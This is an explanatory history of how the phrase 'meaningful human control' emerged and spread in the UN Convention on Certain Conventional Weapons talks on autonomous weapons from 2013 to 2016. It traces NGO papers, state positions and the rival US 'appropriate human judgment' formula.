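# How "meaningful human control" became the central concept in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2016

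## Who coined "meaningful human control", and how did the issue reach Geneva?

"Meaningful human control" refers to the control people should keep when weapons become able to pick their own targets. The British non-governmental organisation (NGO) Article 36 put the phrase into circulation in April 2013, in a short paper about British defence policy. That November, the member states of a weapons treaty agreed to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, and within two years the phrase had become the main reference point of their talks.

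### The treaty, the weapons and the law

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States concluded it in 1980, and by 2016 it had 123 members, or "high contracting parties", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of NGOs. The convention is a framework, and its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal, whether for a new protocol or for a few days of talks.

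In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. Campaigners have pointed to it ever since as proof that states can outlaw a weapon in advance.

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, used much the same definition in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), and noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch accepted it. The CCW's own term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which its members did not define in these years. An armed drone doesn't meet Heyns's definition, because a distant crew decides when to fire. Guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which detects, tracks and shoots at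 incoming missiles by itself, are harder to classify. Many writers call these "automatic", since they react in a set way in a predictable setting, and keep "autonomous" for machines that work in open and changing surroundings. Autonomous weapons are much harder to single out than lasers built to blind people. Heyns warned that clear lines would be difficult to find, because robotics advances gradually and the same technology has civilian and military uses.

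Much of the argument concerns whether such a machine could obey international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps beforehand, such as verifying the target and choosing means that spare civilians. These rules apply to an "attack", a unit of military action that may include several strikes.

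The NGO Article 36 is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which is part of this same body of law. That article requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. States conduct it themselves and need not disclose the outcome.

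### "Human control" before the adjective

People had been talking about human control of robotic weapons for some years. Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009, and its *Mission Statement* (2009) already included the principle that machines should not make the decision to kill people. At a workshop in Berlin the next year, a majority of participants endorsed a longer statement. They called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and warned of the "loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war. Other participants disagreed with the text. (ICRAC dates the endorsement to October 2010, but an excerpt was already online on 25 September.) Mark Gubrud, who had presented the first version, called the idea behind it the "Principle of Human Control". In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*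 (2012), he explained that he wanted ICRAC to declare it as a new principle because he did not think existing law necessarily contained it.

Defence ministries were using the same vocabulary. The Pentagon wrote in a planning document for 2011 to 2036 that decisions over the use of force would stay "under human control" for the foreseeable future. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence said it currently had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes both statements, calls them laudable and points out that neither ruled out a change of policy.

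The NGO Article 36 first took up autonomous weapons in March 2012, when it called for a ban. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes compared these weapons to landmines because both respond to a signal with force, whether the signal is a footstep on a mine or an outline detected by an infra-red sensor. They wanted to draw the line at fully autonomous targeting, with some consideration for missile defence, and did not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* later described it as the first NGO to call for a ban, which is fair only if one excludes ICRAC, whose members had proposed a prohibition more than two years earlier. In October 2012, Article 36, Human Rights Watch and other groups met in New York and agreed to campaign together. Many of those present had worked on the campaigns against landmines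 and cluster munitions.

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on 19 November 2012, called for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, because that requires an understanding of human intentions, and that nobody could fairly be punished for the robot's crimes. The report sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command, one with a human "on the loop" can be overridden, and one with the human "out of the loop" acts alone. But the report also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was on the loop with too little supervision to matter. One of its cases was C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar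 rounds. According to the report, the operator had about half a second to veto the machine.

### The British promise and the April 2013 paper

On 26 March 2013 a member of the House of Lords asked whether autonomous systems had merit for defence against missiles and torpedoes, even with a manual override. Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, replied that automatic systems, like a car's gearbox, respond to a few stimuli in the same way each time, while fully autonomous ones might not be entirely predictable. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record, quotes his promise that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control". Earlier that month he had written that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a human involved in the command decision.

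Article 36 welcomed the promise, then compared it with the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes in full a passage from Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, dated 30 March 2011 (BASIC, *The UK and Armed Drones*, 2013). The passage describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without recourse to higher human authority. It added that "this would be entirely legal" provided the controlling system could be shown to assess the principles of humanitarian law properly and to satisfy the rules of engagement.

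The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can promise never to do something it believes is lawful. The ministry also called such an operation a considerable technological challenge, and thought distinction and proportionality would be especially hard for a machine. But if the law allowed an aircraft to attack on its own, only policy prevented this, and nobody in government had explained what "human control" meant. Article 36 also objected to the ministry treating the legal rules as a software problem. It argued that the rules require moral judgement from people who are free to obey or break them, and that handing that judgement to a machine would change the nature of the law.

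Article 36 meant the word "meaningful" to close the gap in the promise. Humans set some parameters of every weapon's mission, Article 36 reasoned, so almost anything could count as "human control". The accompanying press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gives the example of a person who orders a system to deploy, after which the system selects and attacks targets by itself. The NGO did not accept this as meaningful control. In a House of Commons debate on 17 June 2013, also recorded in Hansard (2013), the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated Lord Astor's promise. Asked about existing weapons that fire automatically, he said the human element lay in setting the parameters. He distinguished these defensive systems from fully autonomous weapons, which he said Britain did not have and would not develop. But Article 36's worry was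 reasonable, because on Burt's account a weapon could count as under human control even if the human's part ended before any target appeared.

Article 36 also changed what humans were supposed to control. Lord Astor had spoken of the operation of weapons systems, which a commander could claim to control throughout a long mission with many engagements. The NGO asked for control over "individual attacks", the level at which the targeting rules apply. It conceded that one attack might include several objects, but argued that control would no longer be meaningful if a machine carried out a series of attacks that each needed fresh consideration of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The paper listed a few requirements for meaningful human control and left the British government to elaborate the concept. The ban was now part of a wider argument that states should accept a positive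 legal duty to keep each attack under meaningful human control, which would prohibit weapons that made such control impossible.

Most accounts credit the NGO Article 36 with coining the term. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, did so in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), and the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* dates the term's first appearance to Article 36's 2013 paper. One of the people who developed the concept, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, credits Richard Moyes. But the words themselves had appeared slightly earlier. On 19 November 2012, the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Gubrud wrote on ICRAC's website that events in point defence, as with the Phalanx guns, occur "too rapidly for meaningful human control or even supervision". Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, so Moyes could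 have read this, but whether he did is unknown. Older uses may well exist, since the words are ordinary English. Gubrud used them in passing to describe a limit on human reaction time, and he thought any treaty would have to make an exception for such guns. Article 36 coined the term in the sense that it turned these words into the name of a legal requirement, which it pressed governments to adopt.

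### From London to the CCW

The web version of the paper is dated 19 April 2013, but Article 36 timed its publicity for 23 April, when it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, wanted a pre-emptive treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons (Mines Action Canada, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2013). At this point, meaningful human control was Article 36's own addition to that demand. "It doesn't seem a lot to ask," Moyes said of it in Article 36's press release.

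Heyns had meanwhile finished his report, dated 9 April, which did not use Article 36's phrase. He was more cautious than the campaigners. He doubted that robots could reliably recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, and thought proportionality required distinctively human judgement. Yet he allowed that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, and that a robot, having no survival instinct, could hold its fire until someone shot at it. He said the overriding question was moral: whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He asked states for national moratoria on the testing, production, transfer, acquisition and use of these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, and he asked the UN to convene a panel of experts.

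The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013, the first time states had discussed the subject in a multilateral meeting. Accounts differ on how many spoke. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), the Campaign's own account, lists 20 states, while the Labour MP Nia Griffith told the Commons there were 24. UNA-UK, the British United Nations association and a member of the campaign in Britain, wrote that 26 saw a need for further debate. Several speakers represented regional or other groups, which may explain part of the difference. Britain stood apart in opposing a moratorium and considering existing law sufficient.

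Britain wanted the CCW to take up the matter, as did Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland and the United States, according to Wareham. Burt confirmed in June that the British government considered the CCW the right forum and the Human Rights Council the wrong one. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* (2014) reports that NGOs also lobbied for a CCW meeting. The CCW's handling of blinding lasers was a precedent in its favour. It also worked by consensus, which gave every state with an interest in autonomous weapons a veto over any outcome.

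France did the diplomatic work. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November. In October, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, he proposed that "an appropriate disarmament forum" discuss the weapons, and 16 states supported using the CCW. By Wareham's count, 44 states made their first public statement on the subject during 2013: 20 in the May debate, nine at the end of October, and 15 during the week of the CCW meeting. Speaking did not commit a state to a ban or to any particular idea of control, and many said only that the question was complex.

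Simon-Michel circulated a draft mandate on 11 November for a three-day informal meeting of experts. Gandenberger (2013) reported on the negotiations in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* for Reaching Critical Will, an NGO project that monitors disarmament talks. India asked for and got a clause tying the discussion to the "objectives and purposes" of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, which would have covered weapons already in service. That proposal failed too, but none of the disappointed states vetoed the mandate.

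On 15 November 2013 the meeting adopted the mandate by consensus. Experts would meet informally for four days, from 13 to 16 May 2014, one day more than France had proposed, to discuss questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would then report to the next annual meeting under his own responsibility, so states would not have to agree on a text. Even a government that opposed any new treaty could accept these terms.

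The mandate did not mention human control. At the November meeting France, Mexico and Pakistan raised concerns about the absence of human intervention in decisions to use lethal force, but NGOs brought the new vocabulary. Article 36 produced a briefing paper for the delegates. Its close ally ICRAC used a different wording, calling for "meaningful human deliberation and control over the use of violence". In London Nash welcomed the mandate and again invoked Lord Astor's promise. Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing threat of killer robots* quotes his statement that the British government agreed with the campaigners that weapons must always be under human control.

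## What did the phrase require, and why was it left open?

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 paper for CCW delegates, centred on the question of what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. The NGO had a partial answer, which started from two cases it expected every government to reject. In one, a weapon roams freely and kills people without reporting to anybody. In the other, a person is "in the loop" but only presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, which a simple switch could do as well.

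*Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36's background paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, turned these cases into the concept's two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and the second is that a person who merely responds to a computer's cue is not in control in any substantive sense. The NGO used "meaningful" for the threshold that such a person fails to reach. The premises rule out only the extremes, and almost every weapon that an army might buy falls between them.

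### From three requirements to four elements

Article 36 published two lists of what control must include. Its April 2013 paper on British policy listed three requirements. For the 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes, the NGO's managing partner, reworked them with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), listed four elements, which Article 36 repeated in its own paper.

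| | April 2013 | April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | No requirement | Predictable, reliable and transparent |
| Information | The target area, the reason for proposing each target, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects | The outcome sought, the technology, the context of use |
| Human action | A positive action to start the attack | Timely judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention |
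| Accountability | The people who assess the information and carry out the attack | These people, and the wider system that produces the weapon and the information |

The main addition is that the weapon's users should understand how it works and know how it will respond, and that its failure should not cause a catastrophe. Control therefore begins with the designers. Roff and Moyes described three layers of control: design, acquisition and training before a war; decisions about attacks during the war; and accountability afterwards.

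The demand for intervention was also new, but it is weaker than it looks. For a weapon that operates over a longer period, Article 36 wrote only that some capacity to stop it "may be necessary". Roff and Moyes thought that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could intervene instead of a human, which is strange in an account of human control.

The lists also set different kinds of test. Whether an operator took a positive action to start an attack is a yes-or-no question, whereas predictability and information are matters of degree. Article 36 accepted that each element needed a test of "sufficiency" but did not say how much would be sufficient. The 2016 version covers much more than the 2013 one, but it doesn't make it any easier for a government to judge whether a particular weapon passes. Roff and Moyes said openly that the decision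 on where to set the threshold would be political.

### Why each attack needs a human judgement

Article 36 called for human control over "individual attacks" for a legal reason, which it explained most fully in 2016. Marco Sassòli, a law professor, had told a Red Cross meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law", meaning that the law binds only people. Article 36 built on this. It argued that a machine that fires at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process, not applying the law, however well its programmers have imitated the rules. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when deciding whether the attack is lawful.

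The next steps come from three provisions of Additional Protocol I:

- Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people. They must also cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances.
- Article 51 treats an attack as indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective. Together with Article 57, it also leaves the judgement of proportionality to the planners.
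- Article 52 counts an object as a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The NGO concluded that people must judge each attack on a specific objective in light of the conditions at the time. A machine therefore may not set its own military objectives, or move from one attack to the next until a person has judged the new attack and has a way to act on that judgement.

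This argument does not depend on how good the machines are, unlike the claim that robots cannot tell civilians from soldiers. A perfectly accurate weapon would still not be one of "those who plan or decide". But a government could accept that people must take the precautions and still ask how much of the checking they may leave to equipment. The British knew the same rules in 2011, and their doctrine said that an aircraft firing on its own sensor data could be entirely legal. Article 36 itself conceded that existing law did not straightforwardly set a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons.

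Another difficulty, as Roff and Moyes pointed out, is that nobody has settled how close together the objects of "an attack" must be, or how long it may last. If a commander sent out a machine to destroy tanks across a whole province for a week and called this one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover everything the machine did. Article 36 warned that commanders could approve a large operation for its broad expected results even though it contained actions that were unlawful in themselves. Roff and Moyes therefore placed the duty at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement, so a general's order for the campaign would not satisfy it.

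Article 36 used the same point against governments that thought national weapons reviews were enough. Reviewers would be testing a weapon against legal concepts that the weapon was helping to stretch. *Human control and autonomous weapons*, the NGO's summary of its papers for the 2016 meeting, welcomed better reviews but called multilateral agreement essential.

### A shell that searches for engines

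The NGO's main example, from November 2013, was an existing type of weapon, sensor-fused artillery shells such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS. A commander chooses an area and fires. The shell's sensors scan that area for anything that fits a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. Nobody has picked out that particular target, and the commander cannot influence which object the shell hits after launch.

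People exercise all their control before the shell is fired. Programmers define the profile. The commander knows the size of the search area and decides where to place it, and should make that decision shortly before firing. Once fired, the shell has a limited time to detonate or neutralise itself.

Heat is only a stand-in for what the commander wants to hit. Article 36 noted that a tractor, lorry or school bus also has a warm engine and could match the profile. In an updated paper for the first expert meeting, Article 36 (2014) added that neither manufacturers nor armies had published which civilian objects might match, or what tests they had done to find out. Better sensors would solve only part of the problem, because the same object can be a lawful target in one place and a protected civilian object in another.

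A great deal therefore depends on what the commander knows about the area. If it is small and fixed, and the shell arrives soon, she can reasonably be expected to know whether there is a bus in it. Over a wider area or a longer search she knows less, because vehicles come and go. Her purpose may also change, and sparing civilians depends more on the heat profile. In 2016 Article 36 stated as a general rule that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less human control. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to know than a small piece of land. The NGO did not give figures for how far or how long these shells search, propose a maximum for either, or say whether the shells met its standard.

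The 2014 paper added the example of the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a target signature in its memory. Its users can confine it to a designated box or stop it from searching before it reaches a certain point. According to a policy brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which Article 36 cited, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan still required a human to monitor the engagement until impact. This is better evidence for the NGO's case than the hypothetical school bus, because a military had decided, about a missile it already owned, that limits on area were no substitute for a person watching when civilians were present.

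Article 36 returned to the problem in 2016, using the example of a group of fighting vehicles. A weapon that strikes them one by one may be acceptable if they are close together in an area the commander knows. As they spread out, she knows less, and eventually a single legal judgement about all of them becomes unreasonable. The NGO admitted that the law does not define that point. Its argument was somewhat circular, since it wanted control over each attack in order to stop "an attack" from growing, but took the term from a body of law that does not define its size. Its best answer was that an attack has grown too large when the person ordering it can no longer tell what it is likely to hit, though it proposed this as a question for states to work on, not as a rule.

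### Control over what?

Many people who took up the phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed this in 2014 and asked what humans were supposed to control: the weapon system, its critical functions (the Red Cross's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each attack. UNIDIR expected some to argue that designers exercise enough control by making a weapon reliable and predictable, even if no human takes part in each targeting decision. The answer matters because someone who holds that view can claim control over a weapon system, but hardly over every attack it makes.

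Even close allies of Article 36 were inconsistent about what humans had to control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the April 2016 meeting, defined the term as control over critical functions and then, in the same paragraph, called for control over individual attacks. The memorandum also cited precedents. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch added the bans on chemical and biological weapons, whose effects nobody can control after release. The mines are the closer parallel, because a person who releases germs or gas still chooses the moment and the first target,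 and loses control only of what follows.

UNIDIR saw four advantages in the phrase. Governments and publics could discuss it without technical knowledge. It named a goal they might share, keeping some control over all weapons, and so spared them from having to predict technology. It was consistent with humanitarian law, and it left room for ethics and the public conscience, which narrower legal or technical approaches tend to push aside. UNIDIR also doubted that a precise definition was necessary, since treaties already ban "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them. (Moyes was among the participants in a meeting that UNIDIR held on the concept in May 2014, and it thanked them for their contributions.)

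UNIDIR acknowledged the problems, however. Military control includes gathering intelligence, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack, and UNIDIR asked whether humans had to control every stage. It also asked how anyone could control a weapon after an enemy had jammed the communications link, which is when militaries find autonomy most attractive.

### Too strict or too vague

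At the May 2014 meeting, the robot arms control committee, ICRAC, proposed a strict minimum standard for meaningful human control. The commander would need complete knowledge of the target area and its surroundings, and would have to be able to respond to any changes after the planning. The commander would also have to think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely accidental effects, and have a means of calling it off quickly.

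Paul Scharre, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, objected that a great many weapons that nobody opposes would fail this test. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, he wrote that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He preferred to ask whether a person or the machine selects the specific target. By his definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target or a particular group of targets, and fully autonomous if the machine chooses and no human can intervene. He knew of only two fully autonomous weapons: the Harpy, an Israeli aircraft that hunts for enemy radars, and a type of torpedo mine. A sensor-fused shell fired at a known column of tanks would presumably be semi-autonomous.

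Scharre's objection was right about ICRAC's text, but it applies much less to Article 36, which in 2013 had asked only for "adequate" information and had not required any means of recalling a weapon. He acknowledged this the next year in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer he wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz. They called "adequate" the more appropriate standard and warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" and lead to bad policy.

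Horowitz and Scharre based their own definition on how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets while a human supervises, without anyone pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of this meaningful control and derived three components from it: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and designers, testers and trainers have done their part to make the weapon controllable.

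This resembles Article 36's lists but omits the individual attack. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the people who design the weapon. They also described two views of the phrase's purpose. Some people saw it as a way to help soldiers comply with the existing law of war. Others wanted a separate principle that would outlaw a weapon without meaningful human control even if its users could obey every existing rule. Article 36 combined elements of both views, since it found the duty implicit in existing law and wanted a treaty to make it explicit. CNAS remained neutral, saying in its April 2015 statement to the CCW that its points did not settle whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it (CNAS 2015).

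Governments also complained that the phrase was vague, and the NGO Article 36 replied that changing the adjective would not help. In 2014 it had said that "significant", "appropriate", "proper" or "necessary" could refer to the same or similar ideas. In 2016 it argued that "appropriate" or "effective" control would be just as vague until states defined what it involved. It still preferred "meaningful" because the word was general and suggested human meaning rather than something bureaucratic, and it suspected that some diplomats simply disliked a formula that states had not invented. Its reply is fair about the adjectives, but it does not address the noun "control" or what humans should control. Article 36 had a firm view on both that others did not share.

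Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, was more worried about what a strict definition might do. An army that took ICRAC's conditions literally might send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, at greater risk to its own crew and to civilians. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) therefore proposed that no interpretation should weaken the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Crootof also disputed one of the main benefits that campaigners promised. Human Rights Watch had argued that a duty of control would close the "accountability gap", because a commander who chose when a weapon fired could be punished for crimes committed with it. Crootof replied that international criminal law punishes only wilful acts, so nobody could be convicted if a well-trained officer deployed a well-tested weapon and it did something unforeseen,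 even though the officer was in control.

### Why an open phrase attracted states

Some of the openness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes wrote that the particulars had stayed open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". But Article 36 wanted that conversation to reach a particular outcome. Its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) repeated its call for a treaty duty and the ban that would follow from it. Two years later, Article 36 proposed to define lethal autonomous weapons as those with elements of autonomy that lack "the necessary forms of human control". Under that definition, states would be determining which weapons to ban when they worked out which forms of control were necessary.

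Scholars have mostly treated the vagueness as an asset. Crootof compared the phrase to the right to life, which states could accept first and argue about later. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states showed an interest in human control that they had not shown in a ban. They give several reasons: the idea is easy to grasp, its "constructive ambiguity" can bridge opposing positions, and it replaces the intractable question of what "autonomous" means with a question about what people ought to do. An Australian Army Research Centre article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, puts more weight on substance, saying the phrase appealed because it addressed accountability, moral responsibility for killing, and the inability of machines to make qualitative judgements.

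These explanations are plausible, but they rest more on the qualities of the phrase than on evidence of what governments were thinking. For instance, UNIDIR argued in 2014 for using the phrase because it was accessible, and Amoroso and Tamburrini quote that argument as a reason for its success.

By Human Rights Watch's count, at least nine states referred to human control at the 2014 expert meeting and at least 27 did in 2015, while only nine had called for a ban by November 2015. The 27 include states that spoke of "appropriate" or "effective" control, and some that only wanted to discuss the idea further. Crootof imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control. The first requires a person to approve every action of a weapon, the second requires only that someone can veto it, and the third considers it enough that people wrote the program.

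## How did states receive the phrase in 2014 and 2015, and what did its opponents prefer?

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first informal meeting of experts, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The UN secretariat counted 87 countries, and the official summary, UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), described the attendance as a record. Few governments had a settled policy on autonomous weapons, but many already commented on human control.

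### May 2014: "many interventions"

Norway included the phrase in its description of autonomous weapons. *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin, 2016), a study by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes Norway's description of systems that find and attack targets, including people, "without a human operator intervening, and without meaningful human control". Anyone who thinks such control is necessary has to reject weapons defined as lacking it. But the description sets two conditions, so a weapon that fires without an operator intervening could still fall outside it if somebody controlled the weapon meaningfully in another way, which Norway did not specify.

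Austria argued that weapons without meaningful human control contravene humanitarian law, and asked states to freeze their programmes. Argentina wanted to concentrate on the concept because weapons that did not exist were hard to define. The Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. Germany called human control "indispensable", but thought the concept might serve only as a guide, not a legal principle. According to Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Britain said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. The Holy See spoke instead of "meaningful human intervention", and Mexico of "a significant level of human control".

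Two governments openly hesitated over the phrase. India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion, and warned that how states framed the debate would affect its outcome. The United States said the phrase did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon.

Wareham concluded that most of the states that spoke had stressed meaningful human control, and that only these two seemed reluctant. Her own notes on the speeches show a more mixed response. Canada wanted to know what the phrase meant. Pakistan, which supported a ban, said the "vague" notion would not satisfy it as an alternative. She listed France as a supporter, but it had endorsed "permanent human control", and a year later it criticised "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's count of at least nine is also hard to reconcile with "most", since dozens of states had spoken.

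Simon-Michel was more careful in his four-page report. *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, a speech for the NGO Article 36 (Boillot, 2014), quotes the key passage, in which Simon-Michel wrote that many interventions had stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy". He added that others thought it needed further study. In Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, campaigners took this as a sign of "emerging consensus". That overstates the report, which described the notion as possibly useful, not as a requirement, and no delegation had to endorse even that description.

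Simon-Michel also listed possible next steps, from sharing best practices to a moratorium or a ban, without choosing among them. When CCW members met that November, the Netherlands wanted to explore meaningful human control in relation to targeting, while Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic", as Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control*. The members still agreed to hold another meeting, a day longer than the first.

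### April 2015: how many supporters?

Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015. The Campaign counted 90 countries attending, while Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counted 88. In January the Campaign had asked Biontino to make meaningful human control a theme of every session. He included it in Tuesday afternoon's session on the characteristics of the weapons, along with autonomy in their critical functions. Maya Brehm, who had been in Article 36's delegation the year before, was one of the four invited speakers at that session.

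The phrase had plainly become more popular by then, though how much more depends on the count. In her report on this meeting, Wareham writes that 32 countries spoke in the opening debate and that 18 of them expressed interest in the concept, but her footnote lists 19. The extra state seems to be Greece, which is not on her list of opening speakers but supported work on the concept later in the week. Without Greece, the count is 18 of 32, or 56 per cent. She also writes that two-thirds of the speakers referred to "meaningful or effective or adequate" control, which would be at least 21 states. The looser wording may explain the difference, but she doesn't name the additional states.

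States also did not have to endorse the phrase to be counted as interested. The 19 include Switzerland, which criticised the phrase the next day, and the Czech Republic, which in 2014 had spoken of the military benefits of autonomous weapons.

Biontino's draft report better describes what the states had in common. He wrote that there "seems to be a widespread understanding" that a weapon would need "some kind of human control" to be legally and ethically acceptable. That wording could fit both Article 36's position and the Pentagon's.

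### The American alternative: judgment

The American formula was older than "meaningful human control", the phrase it competed with. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, five months before Article 36 published its paper. The directive required autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

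In the *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), Michael Meier, who led the American delegation, said the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Anyone proposing such a weapon would need approval from senior officials and would have to meet technical criteria that the Pentagon had designed to make failures less likely and less harmful. However, according to the *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015), human-supervised weapons did not need this senior approval if they defended crewed bases or vehicles against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number. These weapons could not select humans as targets.

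This exception helps to explain the American objection to "control". According to Wareham's notes, the delegation said people could read the phrase too narrowly and miss much of what humans do. When missiles are seconds away from a ship, the crew can hardly assess each one. The safety of the system then depends on the engineers who tested it, the reviewers who approved it, and the commander who decided to switch it on in that place. The United States wanted a term that covered all these people, and said human judgment was necessary at every stage of development, acquisition and use. A person at a button could satisfy a rule about the moment of firing even if nobody had tested the weapon properly.

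The United States also complained that "meaningful human control" was ambiguous, but Article 36's reply about adjectives applies to "appropriate" too. The US directive did come with a procedure, which "meaningful human control" lacked. The procedure specified which American officials had to sign, but it did not give other governments a minimum level of human judgment below which the United States would refuse to go.

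Israel took a similar view and put even more weight on the early stages. It told the meeting that human judgment would be part of research, programming, testing, review, approval and the decision to use a weapon. It said the machines "will operate as designed and programmed by humans" and would not make decisions themselves. Israel also observed that the states using the phrase "meaningful human control" understood it in different ways. It was the only speaker in the opening debate to suggest that autonomous weapons might bring benefits, including better compliance with humanitarian law.

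### Objections from France, Switzerland and Asia

France had no plans for autonomous weapons that fire by themselves, and said it relied entirely on humans for decisions to fire. It objected that meaningful human control was "too vague" a notion for identifying such weapons. It found "autonomy" more specific and suggested looking at predictability. Boulanin explains that France worried that an autonomous weapon, unlike an automated one, would be to some extent unpredictable.

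Predictability has an advantage over "meaningful" because an engineer can investigate it. The choice of test also decided which weapons states would discuss. Boulanin notes that separating "autonomous" from "automated" would exclude the BONUS shell, the Brimstone missile and the Phalanx gun. The first two were Article 36's main examples of weapons that already strained human control. The French approach left both out of the discussion, even if a commander who fired one knew very little about what it would hit. France still said on the last day that it wanted to keep discussing meaningful human control.

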